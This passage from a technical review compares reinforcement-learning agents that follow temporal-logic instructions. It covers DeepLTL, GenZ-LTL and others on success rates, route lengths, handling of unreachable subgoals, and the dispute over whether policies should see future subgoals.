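| Agent | What the policy receives | Original instructions: success | Steps | Longer instructions: success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Remaining formula | 57% | 331 | 12% | 886 |
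| GCRL-LTL | One subgoal | 88% | 305 | 70% | 606 |
| DeepLTL | Sequence of subgoals | 91% | 220 | 87% | 505 |
| GenZ-LTL | One subgoal | 99% | 255 | 98% | 409 |

GenZ-LTL had the highest success rate on both sets, but DeepLTL took 12% to 14% fewer steps on each of the four original instructions. Some of this difference could arise because DeepLTL's average leaves out more failed trials, which may have been the harder ones. But Jackermeier and Abate's own step counts for DeepLTL on the same instructions are slightly lower still, so its short routes don't depend on who ran the test.

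DeepLTL lost this advantage on the longer instructions, where it took 24% more steps than GenZ-LTL. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sequences being longer than those DeepLTL had trained on. In another test, with up to 12 colours in a row, GenZ-LTL kept a high success rate while DeepLTL's fell. But DeepLTL had 98% success on 12 letters in LetterWorld, so its performance on long sequences seems to depend on the environment.

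The results in LetterWorld also depend on how the agents choose their actions. Guo and colleagues report 87% success for DeepLTL on four instructions, compared with 97% to 100% in the DeepLTL paper. They always used the policy's most probable action, whereas the original test allowed some randomness. They found that randomness raised DeepLTL's success rate but also made it violate instructions more often.

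GenZ-LTL's advantage was larger on instructions that never end. When the robot had to keep visiting blue and green while avoiding the other two colours, GenZ-LTL violated the instruction in 7% of trials, compared with 39% for DeepLTL.

These results don't show that GenZ-LTL generalised better because its policy receives one subgoal at a time. GCRL-LTL also gives its policy one subgoal at a time, yet its success rate on the longer instructions was 28 percentage points lower than GenZ-LTL's, a larger gap than the 11 points between DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL. The hard constraint and the simpler observations may therefore matter more than the number of subgoals. Guo and colleagues found that each of these features improved performance, but they didn't test a version of GenZ-LTL that also receives the next subgoal.

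The same problem affects their test with a simulated ant in ZoneEnv. On the original instructions, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% of trials and DeepLTL in 9%. Guo and colleagues explain that a headfirst fall ends the episode and that DeepLTL, which only receives a penalty for falling, had trouble learning to walk. If an agent can't walk reliably, its success rate is weak evidence about the value of knowing the next subgoal.

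### When a subgoal can't be met

Guo and colleagues describe their method, GenZ-LTL, as myopic and accept that looking ahead may help an agent finish in fewer steps. They also concede that it can fail on an instruction that is possible to complete, because it chooses subgoals greedily, one after another. They suggest that if the agent could restart in the same environment, it could try the other subgoal sequences from the beginning.

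GenZ-LTL can abandon a subgoal that it can't reach. It sets a time limit somewhat above the longest time any subgoal took once training had settled. If the agent exceeds the limit, it marks the subgoal as impossible and switches to the best remaining alternative, or reports failure if none is left.

For example, one instruction is to reach either a place that is both blue and green or a magenta zone, while avoiding yellow. If the blue and green zones don't overlap, the first option is impossible. The other agents got stuck trying it, but GenZ-LTL switched to the magenta zone. Switching is safe here because the robot avoids yellow throughout the failed attempt.

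The time limit doesn't help once an agent has reached a subgoal in a way that blocks the next one. In the map with locking doors, an agent told to reach blue and then green might enter the wrong room. It would reach blue but be unable to leave, and would then run out of time looking for green, with no alternative left.

### Newer methods and what remains in dispute

In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) still favour giving the policy the whole sequence. They repeat the objection that handling one subgoal at a time can be myopic, again using the example of a room that locks on entry. Their new policy treats the current subgoal as its most important input and uses attention to learn how much weight to give each later one. They also replace long lists of acceptable label combinations with short logical formulas,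 so what the agent learns about reaching a and b separately can help it reach both at once. They report better results than existing methods across a wide range of tasks.

*LTL2Action*'s results on longer instructions suggested that a policy can generalise while still considering what comes later, and *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives further support. The best method in its comparison scored a perfect 1.00 on ZoneEnv instructions with things to avoid, including those with longer sequences than in training. The best score fell to 0.74 when the instructions had more parts to complete in parallel.

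Both sides accept that an agent that ignores later subgoals can take a longer route or miss a solution. They disagree mainly about how much this matters compared with following long, unfamiliar instructions without violating them. For short instructions like those in training, DeepLTL's faster routes may be worth a somewhat lower success rate. If a violation would be serious, the evidence from ZoneEnv favours GenZ-LTL.

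Their one factual disagreement is about whether including later subgoals in the input makes a policy generalise worse. Vaezipoor and colleagues found no sign that it does, while Guo and colleagues argue that it does. Their agents differ in too many other ways to settle the question. A fairer test would give GenZ-LTL a third set of distance readings, for the zone it must reach after the current one, and reward it for reaching both. Like GCP-2, this agent would prepare for two goals, but it still wouldn't need to learn every combination of colours.

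The test would also need maps where a bad choice can block the route. ZoneEnv has no locking doors, and LetterWorld always has a direct path between two letters that doesn't touch any others, according to *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026). In both environments, choosing the wrong blue zone or the wrong copy of a letter usually only delays the agent, so the standard tests show little about how often a one-subgoal agent would get trapped.
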